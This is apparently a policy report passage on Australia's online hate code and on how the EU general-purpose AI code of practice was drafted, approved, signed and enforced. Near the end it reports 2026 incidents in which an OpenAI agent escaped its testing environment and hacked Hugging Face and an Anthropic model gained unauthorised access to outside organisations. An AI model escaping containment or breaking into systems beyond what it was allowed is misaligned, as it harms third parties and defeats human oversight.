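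She had a European code in mind, according to Australian Jewish News' *'Fly swatter for killer bees'*. The European Commission agreed the first version with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in 2016. A revised version gained formal status under the Digital Services Act in January 2025. Its signatories promise to review at least two-thirds of hate speech notices from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours, and to let those organisations test whether they do.

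Australian industry therefore did not write this code, and eSafety had no part in approving it. eSafety's account of the rules for industry in its *Inquiry into racism, hate and violence directed at Aboriginal and Torres Strait* (2026) does not mention a hate code. The codes and standards on illegal material cover hate only when it also falls into a category such as pro-terror material. eSafety can order the removal of serious abuse aimed at a particular Australian, but it cannot take formal action under its adult abuse scheme over a post that attacks a whole group.

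That leaves out much of what people encounter. In eSafety's survey of 5,304 adults in November 2022, 34% of First Nations adults had personally experienced online hate in the previous year, twice the rate among other adults, and 57% had seen it.

#### A code without a definition

Making the European code binding in Australia would be difficult because the code relies on European and national laws that define illegal hate speech, whereas Australia's Online Safety Act does not define online hate. Inman Grant said that a clearer legal definition was needed (Maguire (2026), in *Australian online hate code pitched as bridge to digital duty of care*). The next day, a senior official told the royal commission that the government had not reached a position on a definition and that her department had not sought legal advice on one.

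A company that must review a notice within 24 hours needs to know what content it is looking for. X had told eSafety that context and intent "may not always be obvious" to its moderators, and that subjective decisions risked excessive enforcement. This is a fair point about individual posts, but it also supports having a definition, which would leave less to each moderator's judgement.

YouTube's representatives supported a duty of care enforced by a regulator, while Meta said it would need to see the details before taking a position. Neither company committed to a mandatory hate code. X had been more dismissive in a late 2025 government survey on the duty of care. Asked which kinds of harmful content platforms should take steps to prevent, it chose "none of the above" for both children and adults, as Australian Jewish News' *Investigations into digital platforms begin* reported.

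Inman Grant argued that platforms already had the systems to detect and remove hateful content but chose not to use them fully in Australia. Meta's evidence partly supports her. In 2025 the company moved to mainly reactive enforcement against hateful content, and its rules allow statements such as "immigrants are criminals" (Maguire (2026), in *Meta documents on allowed 'offensive' speech scrutinized at Australian inquiry*). But the European code's main target is for how quickly companies review notices, so a company could meet it while still waiting for someone to complain.

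#### Overtaken by the duty of care

Inman Grant had proposed the code as a temporary measure because she expected the duty of care to take up to two years to legislate. Parliament passed the duty of care less than five months later. According to Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026), the law makes companies act against harmful content and features before anyone complains. This goes further than the European code's promise on notices.

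The new law weakens the case for a stopgap but does not remove it, because the duty may not take effect until late 2027 and may not cover much hate speech even then. In July, the bill's drafting instructions left out attacks on groups based on characteristics such as race or religion, although the Rickard review had recommended including them. The official responsible said it would be very difficult to prove intent to harm a group of Australians when so much online hate is generic. She expected design rules to help instead, by stopping platforms from recommending or promoting such material.

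The royal commission may still take up the question. Its counsel, Richard Lancaster, said the law had to impose duties on platforms because they were "not taking care of the problem themselves" (Australian Jewish News' *Withering assessment*). At its last hearing, the commission said it aimed to deliver its final report on 18 December 2026.

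## How the EU code for general-purpose AI was written

In the earlier cases, industry wrote the text and a public authority reacted to it, but 13 independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. They were chosen by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Companies could only comment, as could campaigners, academics, publishers and others, about 1,000 participants in all. The companies still influenced the code, and some of that influence is unusually easy to trace because the experts explained many of their early changes in writing.

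### Who took part, and on what terms

The AI Act describes the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models only in broad terms. The voluntary code sets out in more detail how companies can meet those duties.

The AI Office chose to give outsiders control of the code's wording, as Article 56 of the Act does not require independent authors. The article lets the AI Office invite model providers (the companies that develop the models) and national authorities to take part in drawing up the code. Civil society groups, academics and independent experts may support the process. According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must ensure that the code covers at least the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

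The 13 experts chaired or vice-chaired four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) states that the AI Office selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests.

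The AI Office picked the code's authors, organised the process, gave legal advice and wrote separate guidelines on which companies and models the rules cover. It also warned, in a box above the second draft's list of risks that companies must assess, that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing whether or not a company signs the code.

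Model providers had separate meetings, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs held more workshops for providers in later rounds. They also met representatives of the member states and, in December, a working group of the European Parliament.

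### Three drafts and a missed deadline

The AI Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The experts began work in October 2024, after a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. They published their *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November. The draft had little detail and left many questions open. Participants had two weeks to comment and sent 354 submissions.

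Three weeks after that deadline, on 19 December, the experts published a much more detailed second draft. They admitted that they had had little time and warned that the clauses they had left unchanged were not necessarily final. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the third draft was due in the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March, after another 336 submissions.

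The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the same experts, cut the number of commitments from 21 to 18 and dropped every performance indicator. The second draft had many, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. The experts said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The lack of such measurable objectives had been one of the main complaints about the EU's 2018 disinformation code.

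Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, but the May deadline passed without a final text. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* described many criticisms and an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks late and about three weeks before the Act's rules for these models began to apply.

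### The three chapters

The transparency chapter applies to most providers, though open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. It contains a form on which a company records information about a model, including how it was trained, what kinds of data were used, what it is for, and how much computing power and energy it needed. The company gives relevant information to businesses that build products on the model, and to the AI Office on request. It must keep old versions of the form for at least ten years.

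The copyright chapter applies to every provider and covers how companies collect training data, what their models produce, and how they deal with complaints.

The safety and security chapter is the longest but covers the fewest companies. It applies only to models "with systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. Wilson Sonsini (2025), a law firm, describes what the chapter asks of a company:

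1. Write a safety and security framework that sets out how it will manage systemic risks.
2. Identify the risks of each model, estimate their likelihood and severity, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
3. Put safeguards in place, such as filtering training data or teaching the model to refuse certain requests, and protect the model from theft and attack.
4. Send the AI Office a report on the model, including five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.
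5. Monitor serious incidents and report them.

Wilson Sonsini found the final version less prescriptive about the framework than the third draft, but some requirements are new, including the random samples.

### Four provisions, draft by draft

The table follows four of the most disputed provisions. The copyright row covers only datasets that a company gets from someone else, because the text on those changed the most.

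| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every covered company must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, without discrimination | The same four |
| Outside evaluation before release | Sufficient independent testing | Only if the model may add new risk or the company lacks expertise | Outside experts still required | Required, with two exemptions |
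| Publication of safety documents | Framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, or similar documents such as model cards | Commitment kept, performance indicators dropped | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Copyright in datasets from others | Reasonable "due diligence" | Seek assurances; otherwise check samples | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed opt-outs | No separate measure |

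#### Systemic risks

The first draft listed six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft merged automated research into the risk of losing human oversight, leaving five. The third removed discrimination from the required list.

In lobbying papers on the second draft, Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording that discrimination should be an optional risk, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated, and the result matches their request. But they sent the papers to member states' governments, and nothing published shows that the papers persuaded the drafters.

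The drafters may also have had a legal reason. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much weaker systems can also discriminate. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that this reading was too narrow, noting that Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. The definition carries more legal weight than the preamble, but the preamble is good evidence of what lawmakers intended, so the drafters could have defended either choice.

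Corporate Europe Observatory was only partly right when it also blamed the second draft for introducing a weaker, optional class of risks. The first draft already said that companies "may" identify further risks, such as large-scale invasions of privacy. The second committed them to considering a list of such risks, which was a slightly stronger duty, and added AI-generated child sexual abuse material to the list. Civil society's main loss came in March, when the code was changed to make companies examine discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

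The final code still names only four risks, but it commits companies to a structured process for finding others, including risks to fundamental rights, so discrimination is not entirely excluded from the code. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final text.

#### Outside evaluation

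Under the first draft, companies would commit to sufficient testing by independent experts before releasing a model with systemic risk. The draft also included a question for readers about when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive.

Providers replied that there were still few qualified evaluators, and that compulsory testing might be onerous and turn into "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted testing to be mandatory. The second draft reported both views and called its revision "a direct response" to the feedback.

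Under the revised text, a company needed outside assessors for a particular risk only if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risks of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it looked for qualified assessors in good faith and found none, it could do the work internally. It could also reject the assessors' conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its report.

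The link between the request and the change is unusually clear here because the people who made the change explained why. They did not name individual companies, but said that "providers, in particular" had raised these concerns.

Industry did less well after that. techUK (2025), a trade association, noted that the third draft still called for independent experts. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, some industry bodies objected to "burdensome" external assessments. Pulse-Z reported that a coalition including the computer scientist Stuart Russell had asked the drafters to make independent checks mandatory.

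The coalition got most of that request. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, reported that the final code requires outside evaluation in most circumstances, despite earlier talk of removing the requirement. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the two exemptions, which are for a company that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator and for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code.

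These exemptions resemble the conditions in the second draft, but the required comparison is stricter. In December 2024 a company could compare its model with any model with systemic risk already on the EU market, but by July it needed one that had been shown to comply.

#### Publishing safety documents

The first draft committed companies to publishing their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models. They could redact details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to an extent the public benefit didn't justify.

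The second draft let companies publish similar documents instead, such as the "model cards" that many already release with a new model. It also suggested deadlines, including five days after release for a model report. The experts said they had revised the commitment after providers complained that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act.

That explanation somewhat exaggerates the concession. According to it, the experts had eased the rules by letting companies redact sensitive commercial information, but the first draft already allowed this in the same words. The new concession was the option to publish model cards.

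The final code requires only summaries, and only if publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that five members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, sent a letter in July complaining that the Commission had allowed text on public transparency to be removed at the last minute. They considered the removals significant, but their letter does not show who asked for them. Providers most likely did, since they had wanted to publish less from the first draft onward.

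The companies had a reasonable legal argument, because Article 55 of the Act requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but does not require them to publish their safety reports. The argument for publication is practical, since outside researchers cannot check a risk assessment they have never seen, and the AI Office has to judge every report without their help.

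#### Copyright

EU law generally allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not opted out. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for respecting copyright and these opt-outs. Many websites opt out through a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit.

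All four versions require companies' crawlers to obey robots.txt. The rules on datasets that companies obtain from others changed much more. In the second draft, a company had to seek assurances about the copyright status of a private dataset. If the assurances were inadequate, it had to examine the dataset's description and random samples. The third draft asked only for reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt. The final code has no separate measure on datasets obtained from others.

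Google and Microsoft had objected that the earlier measures would reverse the burden of proof by making them prove their compliance. The later texts suited them much better, but the evidence that they influenced the changes is again only that the changes matched their requests. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) wrote that their copyright section kept the core of earlier drafts in "a simplified and clearer form", but they did not say who had asked for the changes.

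The third draft also weakened a promise to stop a model from memorising protected works so closely that it reproduces them, changing "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts". Corporate Europe Observatory mistakenly wrote that "reasonable efforts" had replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model, which would have been a larger weakening. The draft kept that ban, which companies must include in their terms of use, but added an exemption for open-source models.

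Some rules became stricter in the third draft. The second draft called for reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access to protected content, while the third barred crawlers from getting around paywalls. The third draft also dropped an exemption that had let small companies refuse to take complaints from rightsholders.

The final code in July gave rightsholders a little more. Under it, companies must publish information about their crawlers and let rightsholders receive automatic notice of updates, both of which the third draft had mentioned only as examples. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, complained that the rules on opt-outs and complaints had become worse.

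These gains did not meet authors' main demand. Nina George of the European Writers' Council wanted companies to identify every copyrighted title they had used, because otherwise writers cannot tell whether anyone has respected their opt-outs. The transparency form requires only categories of data sources. Nicole Pfister Fetz, the council's secretary general, objected that companies had taken writers' works without asking, and that "now we have to prove they used it".

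### The evidence of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl made the most detailed case that companies had an unfair advantage. They interviewed participants and analysed lobbying papers, some of them confidential, and published their findings at the end of April 2025, before the code was finished.

They found that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the organisations reportedly invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to those workshops. In the working groups, these organisations submitted questions in advance through an online tool, and other participants voted on the questions. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings, but could respond with emojis.

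The Commission had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, but the report's sources said it did not. The chairs planned workshops for civil society after the third draft, but van der Geest said participants in the only one held were told to expect just minor changes.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a Commission spokesperson's reply that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". The claim about channels is hard to accept because the Commission had announced dedicated workshops for providers. The Commission could have made a better defence by pointing out that Article 56 singles out providers as participants and that the drafters needed to know whether the companies could carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank,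 thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office had also included civil society although the Act did not require it.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but attending a crowded online meeting was worth much less than attending a workshop with the chairs. Large companies also had more staff to read long drafts at short notice. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted that even people who praised the process as inclusive found its speed and technical demands an obstacle.

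The campaign groups' evidence has limits because the groups exist mainly to oppose corporate lobbying, several of their sources were anonymous, and they made at least one error, on copyright. The Commission's announcements confirm much of their account of who attended which meetings, so that account is stronger than their explanation of why the text changed.

#### The consultants

The groups also objected to the AI Office's consultants: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. Wavestone had a contract to promote Microsoft's AI assistant in France, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and the think tank's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in June the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates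 poor administration by EU bodies.

Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The consultants did not write the code, but this work could have affected which arguments stood out. Nobody has shown that they slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

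#### Pressure from Washington and from Parliament

Companies could also threaten not to sign. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The Commission confirmed receiving it, but there is no public evidence that the letter changed any particular clause.

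The Commission had already shown some sympathy. In February, after criticism from Meta and Google, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The experts were independent of her, but they knew the Commission wanted companies to sign.

In June 2025, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati, of the research group The Future Society, argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by the number of big companies that signed, which let companies use a refusal to sign as leverage. They also wrote that leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, but gave no source. In their July letter, the members of the European Parliament similarly wrote that most providers had "reportedly"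 seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted. If that is true, companies had a last chance to object, which other participants lacked.

In March, members of the European Parliament who had helped to shape the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen about the code's treatment of fundamental rights. Fortune (2025) reported that they feared the EU would weaken its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that they asked her to reject the code "if necessary". The Commission had the power to refuse the code, even though its own office had chosen the drafters, but it later approved the final version.

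### Too burdensome, or too deferential?

Industry maintained to the end that the code was too demanding. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called the second draft "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". It also described the working groups as led by "members of civil society", although the leaders were mostly academics and researchers. CCIA considered even the final version too prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act.

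The strongest support for that complaint is the rule on outside evaluation. The Act requires companies to evaluate their models but does not clearly require them to hire outside evaluators each time, while the final code normally does. The stricter duties on crawlers and handling complaints also add work. But the complaint fits the other provisions poorly. Companies have fewer named risks to assess than in the first draft, they have to publish much less, and they have no specific duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets.

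Civil society groups thought the drafters had made too many concessions. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) warned that the third draft had moved further from the Act's spirit of transparency and protection of fundamental rights. Some participants lost patience with the process, and Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared that the minimum standards would fall further if they left.

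The drafts support them on discrimination, datasets and, above all, publication, where the experts themselves attributed the first weakening of the text to providers. The charge is much weaker on outside evaluation. The experts weakened that requirement in December 2024, but it survived the months of heaviest lobbying and ended up stricter than in the second draft.

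## Approval, signature and enforcement of the EU code for general-purpose AI

The experts who wrote the EU's code for general-purpose AI delivered it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission declared it adequate on 1 August, the day before the AI Act's duties for model developers began to apply. If the Commission had found the code inadequate, it could have written its own rules. Most of the best-known Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only one of the three chapters. The AI Office could not enforce the duties until August 2026. By October it was reportedly investigating two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

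### The Commission's powers over a finished code

Under the original Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether a code covered the Act's duties for general-purpose models and publish their findings. The Commission could also approve the code through an implementing act, a legal measure that a committee of member states votes on first. Approval would have given the code "general validity" throughout the EU. EU data protection law uses the same phrase for voluntary codes, so approval probably would not have bound companies that had not signed.

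*Article 56* also allowed the Commission to impose common rules in place of a code, again by implementing act, if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate.

| Power | Original Article 56 | Use on the 2025 code | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess whether the code is adequate | AI Office and AI Board | Both found it adequate | Commission, after hearing the Board |
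| Approve the code by implementing act | Commission | Not used | Abolished |
| Impose common rules | Commission | Not used | Unchanged |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that simplified parts of the AI Act, abolished the approval power before the Commission had used it. It also reduced the role of the AI Board, through which member states had assessed codes jointly with the AI Office. The Commission now assesses codes alone, although it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

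The Omnibus did not change the Commission's power to replace the code with common rules, but that power may have expired. Article 56 applies the date of 2 August 2025 to an unfinished code, but not clearly to an inadequate one. If the date covers only an unfinished code, the Commission could change its mind about the code years later and impose common rules. *Recital 117*, reproduced from the Act's preamble by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports a narrower reading. It describes common rules as an option if the code is unfinished or inadequate "by the time this Regulation becomes applicable", a date that has passed. The article carries more legal weight than the preamble, but the doubt gives companies less reason to fear the power.

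### An approval with two reservations

The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by a civil society project, the Commission found that the code's 12 commitments "adequately" covered the Act's duties. It also thought the code set clear objectives and gave companies practical tools, such as the form for documenting a model. The AI Board reached the same conclusion, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

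The Commission noted that the code has no formal performance indicators, which the experts had dropped from their third draft, but considered its reporting commitments adequate for the time being. It also noted that following the code does not replace a company's other duties under EU law, particularly on copyright. A company that meets every commitment in the copyright chapter could therefore still lose a case against a publisher.

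Neither reservation was a condition of approval. The Commission kept the right to reassess the code and call for revisions, and the AI Office is due to review it at least every two years.

#### Could the Commission have refused?

The Commission would have found it difficult to refuse the code because it received the text only 23 days before the duties applied. That was too little time to draft common rules and put them to a vote of the member states. In Australia, eSafety had needed almost 13 months to replace the two codes it refused.

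The Commission had also begun to collect signatures. The European Commission's *General FAQ* asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, the day the Commission published its verdict on the code. Rejecting the code after that would have embarrassed the Commission and the companies that had signed. It would also have meant rejecting the work of drafters whom the Commission's AI Office had chosen and advised.

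Rejecting the code would have done less damage than the timetable suggests. The Act's duties applied from 2 August 2025 with or without a code. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office could enforce them only a year later for new models, and two years later for models already on the market. The Commission could have used that time to write common rules. Until then, companies would have had to interpret some very broad duties themselves. The think tank interface thought the code was needed because European standards bodies, which would normally supply the detail on how to comply, could take years.

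The Commission could therefore have refused the code, but had little reason to. Its staff had worked with the experts throughout, so it had many chances to object before July. If it also allowed late removals from the text, as members of the European Parliament alleged, it had even less need to refuse the code formally. eSafety also commented on early drafts of the Australian codes but, unlike the Commission, did not choose the people who wrote them.

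### How companies can reject a code

A company can refuse to sign the code, sign only some of its chapters, or withdraw its signature at any time. If the AI Office updates the code, signatories can decide whether to sign the new version. They cannot pick individual measures, as platforms can under the EU disinformation code. A company that dislikes one copyright measure has to leave out the whole copyright chapter, and loses the benefits of signing for that subject.

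Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The complaint that it goes beyond the Act has some basis, especially in the rule on outside evaluation. The complaint about legal uncertainty is more surprising, because legal certainty was the main benefit the Commission offered to signatories. But signatories also give the AI Office detailed promises to check, and a company may feel safer defending its own reading of the Act.

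Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI would sign only the safety and security chapter. In the statement carried by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. The chapter it accepted is the longest of the three, so the amount of work was probably not its main objection.

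The Commission's current list of signatories is as follows.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code: best-known American developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Signed the whole code: others | Aleph Alpha, Mistral AI, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
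| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |

The code has 21 full signatories, fewer than the 26 that Euronews counted on 1 August 2025. Accexible, for example, was on an earlier European Commission list but is not on the current one. The Commission does not say why some names are no longer listed. None of the largest developers known to have signed in 2025 has left. The major Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, and are not on the current list.

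#### What a company must do instead

The AI Act binds a company whether or not it signs. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that stays outside the code must:

- report to the AI Office the measures it has taken
- explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for example in a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's measures
- be prepared for more requests for information and for access to its models.

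For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they keep their commitments. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline to sign the code, but the gap analysis means that even a company outside the code may have to measure itself against it. Interface observed that the text shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, goes further in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writing that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters "another way".

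If he is right, the AI Office treats the code as close to compulsory, even though companies that haven't signed it are legally bound only by the Act. That gives the American complaint some support. But a non-signatory can still argue that a different measure works as well as the one in the code, which Australian companies cannot do under a registered industry code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

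During the first year, the AI Office could ask for cooperation but could not impose penalties. It promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to meet all their commitments, such as those on cybersecurity.

Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the AI Office can now:

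1. demand documents and information (Article 91)
2. evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92)
3. order a company to correct a problem, or to take a model off the market (Article 93)
4. impose fines (Article 101).

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the detailed procedures that followed on 10 August, which cover how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission selects outside experts, and how a company can respond before the Commission fines it.

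#### A small staff

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office has to assess models from some of the world's richest companies, whose safety teams know the models far better than its staff do.

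The AI Office has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and businesses that build products on other companies' models.

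The Omnibus says the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but without changing the EU's normal budget process, so it doesn't guarantee a specific number of staff. The code should make the office's work easier because signatories report on the same commitments in a similar form. But a small team may come to depend on those reports because it has no time to test their claims.

#### How OpenAI describes its compliance

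Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The Yicai article lists practices OpenAI relies on, including testing before release, "system cards" that describe each model, a network of outsiders who try to make models misbehave, and a public document on how its models should act.

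OpenAI had most of these practices before the code existed. That makes compliance easier and suggests that the experts drew on what leading companies already did. It also makes it hard to tell whether the code has changed OpenAI's behaviour, and the final code requires companies to publish so little that outsiders will struggle to find out.

#### The first formal requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler notes that companies with models that pose systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

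The Commission's Henna Virkkunen described the questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some providers did not receive the questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

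The AI Office separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Since the code has only 22 full and partial signatories, some of these companies cannot have signed any part of it. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

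*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating two large signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

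Both companies were questioned even though they had signed the code. Because the incidents prompted the investigation, it does not show whether signatories generally face fewer requests than other companies.

The investigation may also test the limits of the Act. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the AI Office probably cannot rely on the code instead, because the code is a way of showing compliance with the Act and gives the office no additional powers. The Commission could reply that an attack on another organisation's systems is more than a laboratory experiment, and that an escape raises doubts about the security of models already on sale, which the Act does cover. The Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss such losses of control.

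#### Has the AI Office been too slow?

According to the Yicai article, Brando Benifei of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He thought the AI Office should act sooner and urged it to use its powers more actively.

The timing of the attack explains part of the problem, since in July the AI Office could not yet compel anyone to answer. It sent its first requests for information three weeks after gaining that power, whereas eSafety took eight months to issue its first formal warning under the Australian standards. The comparison slightly favours the AI Office, because eSafety had to establish a breach before issuing a warning, while the AI Office could request information without doing so. Benifei's criticism applies better to the first year, when signatories had already promised to monitor and report serious incidents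 and the office had to rely largely on their cooperation.

### Interpreting the code after companies have signed

The Commission has begun to answer some questions that the code left open. On 28 October 2026, the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8. This commitment, in the safety and security chapter, covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Its first measure requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work.

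The report interprets these words much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, using their ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the measure. It then compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist for companies. It also covers, more briefly, the measures on giving the responsible people enough resources and promoting a healthy attitude to risk.

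Companies did not agree to the checklist when they signed the code, and the report does not change the code's text. But a company that ignores the checklist would need a good explanation if the AI Office asked for one. By interpreting the code, the Commission can therefore gain some of the influence over detail that it left to the experts in 2025.

Signatories can also influence how the code is interpreted. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. Civil society groups and authors' organisations commented on every draft but have no obvious place in the taskforce, even though its decisions could matter as much to them as the wording they contested.

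### The code on AI-generated content

A second code under the AI Act followed a similar path in 2026. It covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, and independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting here too. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, it has separate sections for two groups:

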